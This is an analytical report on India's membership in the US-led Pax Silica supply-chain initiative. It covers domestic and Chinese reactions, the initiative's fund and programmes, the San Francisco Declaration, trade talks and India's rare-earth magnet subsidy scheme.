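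The Wire's commentator also suspects that Washington wants India to obtain rare earths from rebel-held northern Myanmar on America's behalf, but admits that most of the argument is speculative. India was already in talks with the Kachin Independence Army, which controls some of the mines, by September 2025, before Pax Silica existed. India's own shortage of rare earths is enough to explain its interest.

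On 23 March, Digvijaya Singh, an upper-house member from the opposition Congress party, asked in Parliament whether signing the declaration "unconditionally" was a step towards digital colonialism, according to ANI's *Congress MP Digvijaya Singh raises concerns over India joining Pax Silica* (2026). He acknowledged that India might gain secure supplies and investment, but asked the government to publish the terms of membership. He also asked whether foreign platforms would process Indians' data and whether the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 would still protect it.

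Three months earlier, his colleague Jairam Ramesh had complained that India was missing out on the group. Congress therefore criticised both India's absence from the group and its decision to join, although a party can consistently want membership and object to the terms.

The declaration and the February statement are both public and neither mentions personal data, which answers Singh's question about terms. Bhushan himself finds no explicit evidence that Pax Silica overrides national data laws. He points out that the 2023 act also covers data processed abroad when a company offers goods or services to Indians, though enforcing it there would be harder. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, similarly told the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi that a separate agreement, the trade framework with the United States, had preserved India's regulatory autonomy over data, according to Daily Excelsior's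 *India-US interim pact in no way restricts India’s regulatory autonomy*.

### Russian oil and strategic autonomy

Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meet* (2026) describes India's policy of strategic autonomy as dealing with several powers without letting any one relationship determine its choices. The hardest test of whether Pax Silica leaves room for this policy is India's purchases of Russian crude, which the United States wants to end.

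Reporters asked Gor about Russian oil straight after the signing. The Wire reported that he spoke of an "agreement" as well as a commitment. He also said the demand was not about India, because Trump wanted nobody to buy Russian oil while the war in Ukraine continued. When journalists asked India's foreign ministry about this later that day, it referred them to the foreign secretary's statement earlier that month that India keeps multiple sources of supply and diversifies them as appropriate to ensure stability. That statement would be true whether India stopped buying Russian oil or only bought less.

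India was already buying less Russian crude before the signing. In January, Russia's share of its crude imports was the lowest in more than three years, according to Reuters figures in The Wire. Pax Silica therefore cannot have caused the decline, and the 25% tariff penalty is a likelier explanation. No commentator on either side gives import figures for the months since, which would be a much better test of India's autonomy than Gor's remarks.

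The United States could press India over Russian oil without Pax Silica. It did so through tariffs before India joined, and the declaration mentions neither Russia nor oil purchases. Membership also did not protect India from tariffs. Hours after the signing, the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, and he responded by announcing a 10% tariff on all countries.

Desai describes a less obvious way membership could affect India's dealings with Russia and Iran. India has its own export-control list for goods with military uses, known as SCOMET. But American export law can still apply to American technology after it leaves the United States. An Indian company that built restricted American chips into a server and sold it to a Russian buyer could comply with Indian law and still face American penalties. Desai calls this a "compliance trap". Any company that uses such chips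 faces this risk, whether or not its government has signed the declaration, but more Indian companies would face it if membership led them to buy more American equipment.

The Wire's commentary describes India as an outlier in Pax Silica. The nine earlier signatories it counts were all NATO members, formal US allies outside NATO, or hosts of American forces, and India was none of these. It also calls India the only member of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, to have joined. This overlooks the UAE, whose case suggests that a country can belong to both groups, though the UAE has much closer military ties to Washington than India does.

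When India signed the Pax Silica Declaration, it had not joined another American initiative, Trump's Board of Peace for Gaza. Five Left parties had urged the government in January to reject a seat on the board, according to CPI(M)'s *India Should Not Join US Constituted Board of Peace* (2026). Kanwal Sibal, a former foreign secretary, wrote on X that membership would have exposed India to indignity, because Trump used the board's meeting to take credit for the ceasefire with Pakistan. The government was evidently still deciding on each American project separately.

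### China's response

Critics also feared that China would punish India for signing. Bhushan thought the decision could complicate India's trade with China, and The Wire's commentator said India might be picking a side in the US–China trade war. Ahmad reported that China had declared its opposition, but the evidence was an article in Global Times, a Communist Party-owned newspaper. The article called the collaboration an attempt to cut China out of the semiconductor supply chain and said it would raise chip prices worldwide.

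The Chinese government was quieter. The Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Remarks from February 15 to 23, 2026* (2026) covers Ukraine, Gaza, Tibet and Japan, but does not mention Pax Silica or India's signing. That week included the Lunar New Year holiday, so the ministry may have said nothing only because no journalist asked. Ten days before the signing, a Chinese vice foreign minister had been in New Delhi for talks that the ministry's *Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu and Indian Foreign Secretary hold China-India Strategic Dialogue* (2026) described as friendly and candid. Both governments were trying to improve relations, which gave Beijing a reason not to make a public issue of the signing.

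Chinese officials objected to similar projects in general terms. On 5 February, Lin opposed "bloc-based rules" in trade when a reporter asked about an American plan for a minerals trading bloc, according to Mo's *Bloc-based rules undermine global trade order* (2026). In July, after India and Japan agreed to work together on critical minerals, his colleague Guo Jiakun said that such cooperation should not target a third party or create exclusive "small blocs", as Xinhua reported in *China says cooperation between countries should not target third party* (2026). This was the closest Beijing came to directly criticising India's supply-chain partnerships, and it was about the agreement with Japan.

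No official or analyst appears to have linked any Chinese measure against India to Pax Silica. By contrast, China added 20 Japanese companies to an export blacklist in the week of Guo's remarks, according to The Straits Times' *China says Japan-India cooperation ‘should not target’ Beijing* (2026), which mentions no such step against India. But Beijing was also in a dispute with Tokyo over Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan, so Japan's treatment is a poor guide to what India can expect.

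China could punish India without announcing it. It still decides, application by application, which Indian companies receive magnets containing dysprosium or terbium, and a licence delayed for political reasons looks the same as one delayed by paperwork. This is the strongest argument for India to remain careful, but it also supports reducing the dependence, which was the main reason for joining.

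India kept doing business with China after February. According to The New Indian Express' *Congress accuses Modi government of 'calibrated capitulation' to China* (2026), Ramesh accused the government in July of "calibrated capitulation" to Beijing. He cited a media report that India had let Chinese power-equipment makers with Indian factories bid for government contracts. Within four months, Congress had accused Modi of giving in to both the United States and China. If the report was accurate, India was not behaving like a member of an anti-Chinese bloc.

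### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The argument about blocs became more serious on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. According to CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO, unlike Pax Silica, will be a formal intergovernmental organisation with a headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called WAICO China's answer on behalf of the Global South, the world's poorer countries, and promised them 5,000 places on AI training courses.

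The founders of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan, Indonesia and Malaysia. India is the only one of the five original BRICS countries missing, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, by the exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* describes India's absence as a decision to stay out.

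India's reluctance to join China's global AI body predates Pax Silica. In 2025, before Modi travelled to China for a regional summit, Indian officials planned to offer tentative support for AI cooperation without joining the body, according to The Economic Times, as cited in Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body*. India was also preparing its own AI summit, where it could promote wider access to AI without helping China lead the effort. It already had its own reasons to avoid an organisation based in Shanghai, and Pax Silica at most added another.

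Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, which shows that a government can sign both texts. The State Department's draft letter against "duplicative" memberships suggests that Washington may not tolerate this for long. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan or made it leave WAICO, Bhushan's claim that members must choose a side would look much stronger.

Singapore could become a second case, but on 9 September it was still only in Pax Silica. Its digital minister told Parliament that day that the country had received an invitation to WAICO and would consider it alongside its other engagements with China, according to MDDI (2026), the minister's department. Singapore's choice would be a more important test than Kazakhstan's, because it was a founding signatory and Helberg had placed it in the nucleus of chip manufacturing. Washington could hardly expel Singapore without damaging the supply chain it wants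 to protect. If Singapore joined WAICO and stayed in Pax Silica, India would have good reason to expect the same freedom.

Some critics think India has already lost standing among poorer countries. CircleID's *AI the squandered opportunity in India* says that by joining Pax Silica at its own summit, India consolidated a geopolitical realignment with troubling consequences for the Global South. Desai takes nearly the opposite view in ThePrint's *Joining Pax Silica is not all positives for India* (2026), arguing that India's credibility with these countries keeps Pax Silica from looking like an elite club. That gives India some bargaining power, but only while other governments still see it as independent.

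### Whether every country can refine its own minerals

Another objection applies to the whole project of reducing dependence on China. Jeffrey Bean, who supports Pax Silica, told Business Standard that if every country responds to China's dominance in refining by trying to build its own industry, all of them will probably fail.

The reasoning is that a refinery or magnet plant has high fixed costs, so its cost per tonne is low only if it sells a lot. China's plants serve the whole world. By the narrower count, India bought 870 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in the year before the shortage, and a factory built for that market alone would have to spread its fixed costs over few tonnes. If Japan, Australia, the United States and European countries each build plants as well, they will compete for the same customers outside China, and Beijing can still push prices down by raising its quotas.

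For magnets, though, a country might reasonably accept a loss. Those 870 tonnes cost ₹306 crore, so if Indian magnets cost twice as much, buyers would pay roughly an extra $35 million a year, which is very little compared with the cost of halting car production. But each car maker would rather buy cheap Chinese magnets and let its competitors keep the Indian plant in business, so the government would have to provide a subsidy or require companies to buy some of their magnets in India.

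Chips are different because the sums are much larger. Kotasthane notes that TSMC has found building factories far more expensive in the United States than in Taiwan. He expects companies to keep demanding subsidies to run costly, underused factories.

Kotasthane sees specialisation as the solution and as Pax Silica's main advantage over purely national programmes. Each member would do what it does best, with enough overlap that the others could cope if one failed. India's geology supports this idea, because its ore has so little heavy rare earth content that it needs a partner to supply these elements, however many refineries it builds. But the signatories have not agreed who should specialise in what, and as Kotasthane admits, voters expect their governments to show national results from international cooperation.

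The Atlantic Council analysts want Pax Silica to also pay for refineries in mineral-producing countries outside the group, because Australia and India cannot meet its needs alone. This would give members more sources of supply. It would also create new competitors for India's refineries, which makes it more urgent to agree on who builds what.

### How much a loose declaration can change

The sceptics think both sides exaggerate. Akbaruddin, who favours membership, calls Pax Silica a "loose framework" for coordinating governments, companies and investors. Bhandari welcomed the signing but advised Indians to "hold our applause" until the details were clear. He also doubts that India will follow Washington's lead. He expects that if India excluded Chinese suppliers from its AI industry, it would do so for its own reasons, as when it dealt with Huawei's role in its telephone networks.

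Kotasthane said the American fact sheet contained many vague announcements and little policy. In April he warned that Pax Silica could become a "paper tiger" without Taiwan, India and the large European economies. India had already joined, and Germany and the European Union followed by June, so this criticism is now much weaker. Taiwan's absence is still a serious gap in a group that aims to secure the supply of chips.

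The Atlantic Council analysts say members must see value in the group "beyond the next three years", roughly the rest of Trump's term. A chip factory or refinery takes years to build and decades to pay off, and a future president could drop a non-binding initiative as easily as Trump dropped Biden's chip-export rule.

The clearest support for the sceptics came on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring export licences for advanced chips bound for companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The department saw a high risk that smugglers would divert the chips to China. Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to China.org.cn's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). The rule covered Singapore even though it had been a Pax Silica member from the first day. India was not on the list, but Singapore's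 inclusion makes it hard to credit India's signature for that.

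## Pax Silica agreements and programmes after India joined

When India signed in February, Pax Silica had ten members and no programmes of its own. Over the next nine months its membership more than doubled, and the State Department announced a fund, a cargo-clearance system and a training course. In November India signed a second declaration. When Helberg returned to New Delhi on 6 December, there was still little public evidence that any money had been spent or anything built.

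### New members and the first talks

Sweden signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 17 March, Finland and the Philippines in mid-April, and Norway on 6 May. Ten more members joined in the week of the second Washington summit in June, according to MLex. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists ten recent members: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union. That brought the total to 24. Italy signed on 31 July, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by a Washington think tank, lists 25 signatories in August.

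Other counts of the members differ, partly because Taiwan takes part without having signed. Bean counts Taiwan, and some lists add Paraguay and Portugal. Bean also reports criticism that the members were chosen inconsistently, since Canada and Mexico are missing.

A larger group gives India more possible suppliers. Chile and Argentina mine much of the world's lithium, and the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. But India also has more rivals for the same projects, because several newcomers can offer minerals or cheap assembly work. On 1 August, Gor also invited Bangladesh to join.

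The EU's entry showed that a member could still favour its own industry. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes international cooperation as contributing to European technological sovereignty, and mentions the Commission's new plan to strengthen Europe's chip supply. Vaishnaw had defended India's signature in much the same way.

Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri met Helberg in Washington on 9 April, during a three-day visit, for India's first high-level talks on Pax Silica after the signing. According to Onmanorama's *India, US deepen tech ties under Pax Silica*, the Indian embassy said they had agreed to advance cooperation under Pax Silica and in other economic and technology work, including AI and critical minerals. The embassy mentioned no project, date or sum of money. The February statement had already promised cooperation on AI and critical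 minerals, so the meeting mainly confirmed that the two governments were still interested.

Krishnan met Helberg on 24 June, the day before the summit opened. They discussed chip manufacturing, the use of AI and access to critical minerals, according to ANI's *US-India AI Partnership* (2026). Helberg said they also discussed the Quad and TRUST, and that many Indian business representatives were attending the summit.

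Two days later, Helberg made his best-known remark about India, telling a reporter who had asked him a question that the country "has the potential to be a comprehensive partner" (IANS, *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch*, 2026). The declaration has no grades of membership, and Helberg attached no benefit to the phrase, though IANS made it sound like a formal status by writing that the Trump administration had identified India as a potential comprehensive partner. He was apparently referring to the range of things India could do, since he went on to mention chip manufacturing, mineral processing, software developers and the country's young population.

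The same reporter asked whether India and the United States could work together on supply-chain risks from China. Helberg said the problem was over-concentration, which was "not unique to China", and that the world relied on too many single points of failure. His answer was milder than his talk of blackmail in February and closer to how Indian officials describe the problem.

Prokerala reported that Helberg told the summit Pax Silica was "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy".

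### The Pax Silica Fund

Helberg announced the largest American contribution on 23 March. The United States would put $250 million into an investment consortium and administer it, according to TTNews' *US Plans $250 Million Stake in Global Supply Chain Fund*. Helberg said the other participants would include the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and two state-owned investors, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi. None of the three immediately responded to requests for comment.

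American officials and the investors would review a list of projects and make decisions jointly, giving priority to minerals, transport and energy. Energy became more important because of the war with Iran and the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of India's imported oil and gas passes.

Reports disagreed about what the $1 trillion figure in the announcement meant. TTNews wrote that Washington would seek as much as $1 trillion in commitments. A version updated the same day, Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026), said instead that the consortium would bring together investors with up to $1 trillion in assets under management. Assets under management are everything an investor already looks after, including shares and property it does not plan to sell to fund projects such as refineries. The second version is much more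 plausible, but it leaves open how much the investors will commit.

Three days later the State Department said it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate $250 million" in foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. The fund would support mining, mineral processing, infrastructure and factories that help secure the supply of chips. This was almost certainly the money Helberg had described, because the sum is the same and the department again hoped for private and state investors.

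When the US government intends to allocate money, Congress still has to appropriate it, and the department has to commit it to a recipient and then pay it out. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article on a little-known site that links to official documents, found no record showing how much of the $250 million had passed any of these stages. A Senate committee has asked the department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, but it made the request in an explanatory statement, which may not be binding.

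No Indian investor was among those Helberg named, and neither government has announced an Indian project that the fund will support. Even if India received the full $250 million, that would be less than a tenth of the cost of Micron's plant in Gujarat and about 13% of the planned budget of India's critical minerals mission. The fund could still help an Indian refinery if it attracted much larger investors, which is its stated purpose.

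### PaxPass and Foundry School

PaxPass is the only programme for which the State Department has published detailed plans. Helberg announced it at the June summit as a way for trusted partners to move valuable AI goods through Panama more quickly, and said the United States was committing $50 million. The State Department's call for applications, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), describes PaxPass as a "Silicon Highway" and explains how it should work.

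A company shipping a container of server parts already has to file customs data, such as the list of cargo on board, and could add optional documents such as invoices. An AI system would compare these records, give the shipment a risk score and alert customs officers to anything odd. The company could also have the goods checked early in their journey. AI models would examine X-ray images and detailed photographs for signs that the contents, density or quantity didn't match the declaration.

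If the container passed, the shipper could join a register of trusted companies, whose goods customs officers would handle in a "Fast Lane". A digitally signed record would follow the container from the freight depot to the port of arrival, so nobody could secretly change the container's history. The department wants such records to eventually connect mines, chip factories, transport companies and final users.

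The records that speed up legitimate shipments would also make it harder to smuggle restricted chips, which is an obvious attraction for Washington. The department also wants an alternative to a "national transportation and logistics platform" that strategic competitors could use for coercion. It doesn't name the platform, but the description fits LOGINK, a Chinese state system that ports in many countries use.

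India is on the department's list of 21 priority countries and economies for the project. The list also includes Indonesia, Vietnam and Turkey, which had not joined Pax Silica, so inclusion does not depend on membership. The project starts with Panama, and India could take part only in a second phase. Until then, India will benefit little, because AI processors usually travel by air and ships between India and the American east coast normally go through the Suez Canal or around Africa rather than through Panama.

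The US government would fund the pilot, and only US companies, universities and non-profit groups could apply to build it. An Indian software firm could work on it as a subcontractor if the State Department approved. The department expects other sources to pay once the pilot ends, normally after two years, so India might have to help fund the system if it joined later.

The call offered up to $50 million, "pending availability of funds", from money Congress had provided to secure chip supply chains. However, the U.S. Department of State's public listing showed expected project funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times points out that this does not prove the money was missing. If the full amount came from the Pax Silica Fund, the project would use a fifth of the fund's planned $250 million before any mine or refinery had benefited.

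The department announced the competition on 12 August, gave applicants only until 20 August and expected work to begin on 30 September. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to verify a recipient, a contract or the start of work, though its search may have missed an award. Bureaucracy Times' *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026) adds that a private platform with overlapping functions was already operating in Panama. That makes the project more technically believable but also raises the question of why it needs a large grant.

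If India joins, its government will have to decide how much customs data to share. Trade records can reveal a company's suppliers, customers and prices. An AI system will also sometimes flag an innocent shipment, and the plans don't fully settle how a company could correct the mistake. Exclusion from the trusted register could put an Indian exporter at a disadvantage even if no rule forbade its goods, because its competitors would clear customs faster. Indian customs officers would keep the legal power to clear or stop cargo in Indian ports.

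Helberg announced a training programme, the **Foundry School**, on the same day, but fewer details are available. According to ANI, it will start with seminars at Stanford University, where leading manufacturers will teach the principles behind successful industrial companies. Stanford and the State Department will also write a curriculum that colleges in member countries can adopt. The programme is intended for entrepreneurs, engineers and managers in advanced manufacturing.

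This manufacturing course could suit India better than PaxPass because India has a fifth of the world's chip designers but few people who have run a chip factory. Seminars cannot replace years of work on a production line, and most Indian engineers would never attend one in California, so the curriculum would matter more to India. Helberg invited institutions in all member countries to use it, but ANI's report of the announcement includes no budget, start date or Indian college.

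### The industrial zone in the Philippines

The most concrete Pax Silica project is in the Philippines. Soon after the country signed in April, the two governments set out plans for a 4,000-acre industrial zone at New Clark City, north of Manila, to house AI infrastructure and factories for chips and other advanced electronics. The site, its size and the Philippine agency in charge of the land are known, whereas the fund's list of projects is unpublished.

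Farmers' groups fear that the zone will take agricultural land and displace rural communities. Environmental groups object to the water and electricity that chip factories and data centres consume. Left-wing members of Congress see it as a threat to national sovereignty. In response to the environmental criticism, the government says the foreign companies will have to cover the costs they impose on others, without extra subsidies.

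The sovereignty argument intensified sharply on 18 May, when Helberg visited the site. Joshua Bingcang, head of the agency responsible for the land, said the United States had asked for American law to apply in the zone and for diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that Manila had refused. A week later Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he had only wanted legal certainty for investors. The State Department did not directly explain the difference between the two accounts.

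Investors reasonably want predictable courts and contracts, but a government can provide those through its own law or through arbitration. Bingcang's account, if correct, describes a much larger demand. India should take it seriously because Helberg, apparently talking about the Philippine project, said at the June summit that he hoped for "a handful of such zones" across the network. The Indian government would face far more opposition for agreeing to put part of its territory under American law than it did for signing the declaration.

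The dispute had not ended by November. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, still called the hub a proposal and reported that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting. There is no sign that construction of factories had started there, let alone production.

India has no announced role in the zone and may lose business to it. The Philippines already has a large chip packaging and testing industry, and India is trying to build one. A company that wants to move this work out of China could choose either country.

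The state of the main programmes in early December was as follows.

| Programme | American public money | India's part | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million planned | No Indian project announced | No confirmed spending |
| PaxPass | Up to $50 million, if available | On the priority list for a second phase | Applications closed; no confirmed recipient |
| Foundry School | No sum announced | Indian colleges could adopt the curriculum | Announced in June |
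| Philippine industrial zone | No sum confirmed | None | Site chosen; large protests |

These are slow results for an "action platform", though not yet a failure. Factories and public grants often take more than a year to arrange, and the fund was only eight months old. The lack of a confirmed PaxPass recipient is harder to excuse, because the State Department had set its own timetable.

### The San Francisco Declaration

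On 15 November Helberg gathered ten governments in San Francisco for what he called a founders' retreat, where they signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the ten countries that had joined Pax Silica by 20 February: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Gor's description of India as a co-founder was flattery when he made it, but in November it got India into a meeting that included only part of the full membership.

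Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. On 25 November a Chinese newspaper still referred to the United States and nine others, so the European signings may have been delayed.

According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which follows the State Department's press release, the governments agreed on a common framework for identifying critical technologies that need more protection. They defined two broad categories, but the particular machines, materials or programs that belong in them still have to be decided. The agreement therefore stops short of the joint list of critical technologies and supply chains that the Financial Times described as the aim.

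The first category, sensitive technologies, covers goods, software, materials, components, manufacturing capabilities and knowledge that are essential to the supply chain. A technology counts as sensitive if its theft, illegal transfer or purchase by a hostile party could give someone a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or endanger national or economic security. A machine that prints advanced chips clearly qualifies. The knowledge of an Indian engineer who helps design those chips might also qualify, so the framework could affect India's main contribution to the chip industry even though India owns few of the designs.

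The second category is critical infrastructure, such as ports, transport and communication networks, energy grids and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories believe that disruption of these systems, hostile control of them or unauthorised exposure of their data could do serious harm. Bhushan and Desai had worried that Pax Silica would give other members access to data about India's electricity grid. If another member requested that data, India could now cite the declaration's warning about unauthorised exposure.

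The framework is the first step of the plan Helberg described at the Hudson Institute in January, when he said members would begin by agreeing on what was sensitive. That step took almost ten months. The next steps included caps on risky dependencies and preferential market access, but the governments announced neither in San Francisco.

| Subject | First declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
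|---|---|---|
| What to protect | "sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure", undefined | The same two categories, with definitions |
| Who protects it | Each country, with cooperation on enforcement | Each country, as part of "a shared endeavour" |
| Economic coercion | Not mentioned | A problem to address |
| Relationship | "trusted partners" | "aligned partners" |
| Organisation | None | Five proposed working groups |
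| Subject matter | AI | "Super Intelligence" |

The change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence", which usually means AI far more capable than people, matters less than it seems because the chips, minerals and cables are the same. Most news reports used "AI".

The AI security agreement places no new legal obligations on India. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation that creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. Any practical measure will depend on later decisions. The *Pax Silica Declaration* already mentions cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies" against "undue access, influence, or control", which is similar to the agreement's call for stronger enforcement of national policies, though several reports treated that call as a new demand.

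India accepted more politically than it had in February. The signatories affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", which is close to the language of an alliance but contains no promise to defend anyone. The phrase "aligned partners" is even more surprising for India, which helped found the Non-Aligned Movement during the Cold War and still describes its policy as strategic autonomy. India also recognised economic coercion as a problem, although its officials had avoided the term at the February ceremony.

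Bureaucracy Times notes that the declaration does not name China, so India can still argue that it applies to any country that misuses its economic power. But the definitions let American officials ask more precise questions. If India lets Chinese companies supply equipment for its power grid, as a media report suggested in July, they can point out that both governments now classify energy networks as critical infrastructure. India could ignore the complaint, but doing so would somewhat damage its reputation as a trusted partner.

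Helberg said the partners had agreed to treat the security of these technologies as "a shared responsibility". He argued that one country may have the skills to design a chip, another the equipment to make it and a third the port it is shipped from, so a single careless member could let the technology leak. This is a good argument for common standards, but it also implies that strict members will want to supervise the others, and the United States has much more power to do that than India has.

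India got less in return than the word "shared" suggests. The signatories stressed the importance of mutually beneficial access to new technology, but they are not reported to have gone beyond the first declaration's promise to "endeavor to provide" it. That promise guaranteed little, since the new US licensing rule for chips covered Singapore the day after it signed.

The five working groups, which were still proposals when the governments signed, are to cover regulation that favours innovation, AI adoption in important industries, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security. The group on industrial hubs could be the most useful for India, since it may help choose the next sites for zones like the one in the Philippines. Helberg had said in January that the groups did not yet exist, so Pax Silica had no working groups for most of its first year.

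China reacted more harshly than it had in February. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's official newspaper, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. It criticised the whole group and was not aimed at India in particular.

### Helberg's return to New Delhi and the trade talks

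Three weeks after the retreat, Helberg returned to New Delhi, where India had joined Pax Silica. An American official told ANI that he would be in India from 5 to 7 December to promote Pax Silica and attend the South Asia Network Global Annual Meet (SANGAM), according to Times of Oman's *US Under Secy Helberg to visit India to advance Pax Silica* (2026). He arrived on 6 December. Gor welcomed him on X and praised his leadership for delivering "wins for the American people".

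The first reports of Helberg's visit mentioned no new agreement, project or funding. IANS's *Top US economic diplomat Helberg in New Delhi* (2026) linked the visit mainly to trade. American trade negotiators led by Brendan Lynch had been in India the same week, and on 3 December the two governments repeated that they wanted a balanced deal.

In February Gor had presented Pax Silica as the next step after an interim trade agreement. Ten months later that agreement was unfinished, and negotiators were still working from the framework of 7 February, which would have set the tariff on Indian goods at 18%.

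Part of the reason is a US Supreme Court ruling on 20 February, a few hours after India signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The Court held that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs did not let a president impose them. The 18% rate was a reduced version of one of those tariffs, so it lost its legal basis less than two weeks after the framework came out. The same day, Trump announced a 10% tariff on all countries under a trade law that limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

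The ruling strengthened India's position for a time. India had negotiated to escape a 50% tariff, and it had less reason to make concessions once the Court struck down the duties behind it. But Trump could still use other trade laws to raise tariffs again. By December, according to IANS, Indian exports faced a rate of up to 25% if the talks failed and 17% if they succeeded.

The 17% rate is only one percentage point lower than the framework's. It is also higher than the 10% that Trump announced after the ruling, although India could never have relied on a temporary tariff. A deal would therefore mainly protect India against worse terms, and would most benefit exporters who compete with countries that already have their own agreements.

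Commerce minister Piyush Goyal said on 27 November that the deal was "close to culmination" and that the two sides were settling the process that had held it up. Indian and American officials have been similarly hopeful before. The next chance to finish it was later in December, when Modi was due to travel to the United States for the G20 summit.

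## India's minerals, chip plants and computing power since the signing

Three chip-packaging plants have started commercial production in India since it signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and in November 2026 the government chose companies to make rare-earth magnets. Most of this progress comes from Indian schemes that are older than Pax Silica, although both governments have an interest in presenting it as a result of their new partnership.

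Two facts help separate the effects of Pax Silica from those of earlier policies: whether a project was announced before India signed on 20 February 2026, and whether a government or company document ties it to Pax Silica. A project that predates the signing cannot owe its existence to it. The lack of such a document is less decisive, because a company may have felt safer investing in India after February without putting that in writing.

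### Rare-earth magnets

India's main response to the magnet shortage of 2025 is a subsidy scheme worth ₹7,280 crore, or about $760 million. The cabinet approved it on 26 November 2025, two weeks before the first governments signed the declaration. It supports factories that turn neodymium-praseodymium oxide into metal and then into finished sintered magnets. According to Prokerala's *Centre receives 20 bids towards manufacturing rare earth minerals* (2026), the government wants five companies to build a combined capacity of 6,000 tonnes a year, with up to 1,200 tonnes each. Each winner gets two years to build its factory and then five years of payments on the magnets it sells.

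The Ministry of Heavy Industries invited proposals for rare earth magnet production on 20 March and opened 20 bids on 13 August. According to Prokerala's *India's scheme for rare earth magnet production gains broad industry participation* (2026), the bidders included Neo Performance Materials of Singapore and Proterial India, part of a Japanese magnet maker. Singapore and Japan are founding members of Pax Silica, and both companies had experience with a technology that China restricts.

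Neither seems to have won. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Rare Earth Stocks* (2026) reported on 19 November that the government had chosen four companies, apparently Coal India, ReNew, Prozeal Green Energy and Midwest Energy. Coal India is a state-owned coal miner, and ReNew and Prozeal are known for renewable power, so they will probably need partners who know how to make magnets. The report gives the four companies' combined capacity as 6,000 tonnes, but at the maximum of 1,200 tonnes each they would reach only 4,800.

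Midwest Energy, for example, bid for the full 1,200 tonnes and asked for a payment of ₹505.05 on every kilogram it sells, according to webindia123's *Govt selects bidder for 1,200-tonne rare earth magnet manufacturing project* (2026). The ministry accepted the bid with a letter of intent, which is not a final award. Midwest has 90 days to deposit a performance security of ₹40 crore, which it would presumably lose if it failed to build. After checking the deposit and the other conditions, the ministry will issue the letter of award that starts the seven-year period. If that happens in early 2027, the payments could continue until about 2034.

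At full output, Midwest would receive about ₹61 crore a year in incentives, or ₹303 crore over five years. Indian buyers paid about ₹3,500 a kilogram for imported rare-earth magnets in the year before the shortage, so the incentive is worth roughly 14% of that price. This should offset the tax refund that Chinese magnet makers get on their raw materials, but it would not protect Midwest if Beijing pushed prices down sharply.

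Midwest's bid is surprisingly low. The scheme's whole budget, spread over five years of production at 6,000 tonnes a year, would pay about ₹2,400 a kilogram, nearly five times what Midwest asked for. The company may be able to make magnets cheaply, or it may have accepted a thin margin to win. Because the incentive depends on sales, the government would keep most of its money if the factory failed, but India would still be short of magnets.

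Midwest has built a ₹250 crore factory in Hyderabad and is commissioning the first phase, with a capacity of 500 tonnes a year. It wants to reach 1,500 tonnes by the end of 2027, which could in principle replace all of India's rare-earth magnet imports. These were 870 tonnes in the year to March 2025, by the narrower count. Midwest's chief executive, Soumya Kollareddy, described the award as a step towards indigenous manufacturing. Neither she nor the reported terms of the letter mention Pax Silica, and the scheme was approved before India signed.

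The full 6,000 tonnes would be about seven times those imports. The factories will probably have to export some of their output, even though demand is growing and the import figure excludes magnets that arrive inside finished motors. In export markets, the factories would compete with Chinese producers without the protection of India's tariffs or purchasing rules.

The supply of rare earths is a tighter limit. They make up roughly 30% of a neodymium magnet's weight, so 6,000 tonnes of magnets would need about 1,800 tonnes of rare-earth metal, before production losses. IREL, the state-owned refiner, planned to produce only 450 tonnes of neodymium in the year to March 2026. Midwest alone would need about 360 tonnes at its full subsidised capacity. The scheme pays for the steps after separation, so it will not by itself increase the supply of oxide.

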